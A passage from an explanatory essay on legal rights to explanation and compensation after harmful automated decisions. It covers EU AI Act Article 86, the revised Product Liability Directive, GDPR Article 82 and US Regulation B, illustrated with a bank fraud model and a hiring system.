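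Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect because of the GDPR. That seems likely for fully automated decisions, but if a manager weighs a system's advice and then rejects someone, that person may have no equivalent right under the GDPR.

None of the three articles appears to cover the bank's fraud model. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. The customer would have to rely on the GDPR, even though the model, unlike Herbert's system, can act before anyone stops it.

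The articles also apply from different dates. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 12 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Omnibus did not change Article 86, which keeps the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* page marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none to that article.

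It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027. April could argue that the list already identifies hiring systems. Her employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The employer might also point out that, under the Omnibus, the act's duties generally apply to high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly. If that limit extends to Article 86, April's right could depend on whether the developer significantly redesigns the system.

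### Proving a defect without an explanation

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), covers products that companies place on the market or first use after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they took every care. The fraud model's developer is its manufacturer. If the bank bought the model, it usually isn't a manufacturer, but it could become one by substantially modifying the model. It would also be one if it had built the model for its own use.

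A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. If 450 wrong labels made the model unsafe, someone it injured would not have to show that the developer's staff were careless to miss them. Foreseeability still matters a little, because the developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own staff didn't know about the defect is not enough.

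A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult if only the developer can inspect the model. The directive helps her in several steps:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
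3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If she gets the evidence but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she can show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes whichever she couldn't prove.

The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

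A claimant could win even if nobody had explained what the model did. Suppose a burst pipe has destroyed the developer's records. The court might not presume a defect from the developer's failure to disclose records it no longer has. But the claimant could use complaints from other pharmacy customers to show that a defect was likely. She could then receive compensation even if the lost records made it impossible to find out whether any employee deserved blame.

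An explanation can also limit how long she has to sue. She generally has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company liable for it, so a letter revealing the bad labels might start that period. Without an explanation, she may have longer to sue, but the evidence may disappear in the meantime.

### Is a frozen payment damage?

The customer at the pharmacy has a more basic problem, because the directive compensates only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. A frozen payment is none of these, since her money is still in the account and losing the use of it for a night doesn't damage it. April has no claim under the directive either if her only loss is the discrimination itself.

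The customer's position would change if she became seriously ill because she missed her medicine. Personal injury is on the list, and compensation would cover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. She would still have to persuade the court that a fraud model that stops an honest payment is unsafe, not merely inaccurate. That could be difficult, since people don't usually think of a fraud model as something that protects their health. If the pharmacy had offered her an emergency supply and she had unreasonably refused it, the court could reduce her compensation.

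If she was only inconvenienced, she would have to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place. She might have a claim under her contract with the bank, depending on its terms and national law. Article 82 of the GDPR also provides compensation for damage, including distress, but only if the bank broke the GDPR, for instance by making automated decisions without a valid exception. A mistaken freeze is not automatically a breach. In December 2023, the CJEU held that liability under Article 82 requires fault, but that courts must presume the organisation was at fault unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The customer could therefore win such a claim without finding out who at the bank did what.

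### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a loan must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must give her the specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, so an invented reason breaks the rule even if it would have justified the refusal. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted against her.

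This duty is the same whether a loan officer or a program made the decision, so an American lender can't avoid it by putting a person at the end of the process. A lender that gives no reasons can be liable for that failure even if it was right to refuse the loan. Similarly, in the case of the manager who deleted the report, the deception was a wrong separate from the freeze.

Regulation B would be little help to the pharmacy customer. It covers credit, and she was paying with her own money. Even if she had used a credit card, the regulation generally doesn't treat declining to authorise a single purchase in a shop as a refusal of credit.

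### Is compensation enough?

Compensation can therefore be available when nobody is to blame, and some countries go much further than the EU. Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return injured people generally can't sue for compensatory damages. A similar fund could pay people injured by an automated system without anyone having to establish whether, say, an engineer had mislabelled the data.

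Some legal scholars would see little missing from such an arrangement. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi says the main aim of accident law, apart from justice, is to reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this approach, an explanation is worth having if it helps an injured person get compensation or helps prevent another accident. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) similarly calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation. That reason for requiring an explanation is weaker if a fund or a legal presumption gets people compensation anyway.

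BEUC also values explanations because they help people detect unlawful conduct and decide whether to complain, which a payment alone doesn't do. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky go further in "Torts as Wrongs" (2010), arguing that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, doesn't merely move losses around but gives victims a way to hold the people who wronged them to account. Someone who receives a cheque from a public fund doesn't get that opportunity. Kiener would add that she may be owed an answer even if nobody wronged her.

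Some evidence suggests that injured people want more than money. For "Why do people sue doctors?" (1994), Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical care. Besides compensation, many wanted an explanation or wanted to prevent the same thing from happening to someone else. These people had chosen to sue and often believed that staff had been careless, so they may not be typical of people harmed by accidents. But their answers are evidence against the idea that victims ask for explanations only to get paid.

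The disagreement matters in practice because a developer can pay to avoid explaining. If it would rather hide its test records than win the case, it can refuse to disclose them, let the court presume a defect, and pay. It could also settle before the court orders disclosure. The injured person then has her money but may never learn about the 450 labels. For Calabresi, her not knowing matters mainly if the labels stay wrong and someone else is injured. For Goldberg and Zipursky, it may also matter to her, even if the developer corrects the labels the next day. Neither the payment nor the correction would satisfy a victim who wants someone punished, a problem Danaher calls the retribution gap.
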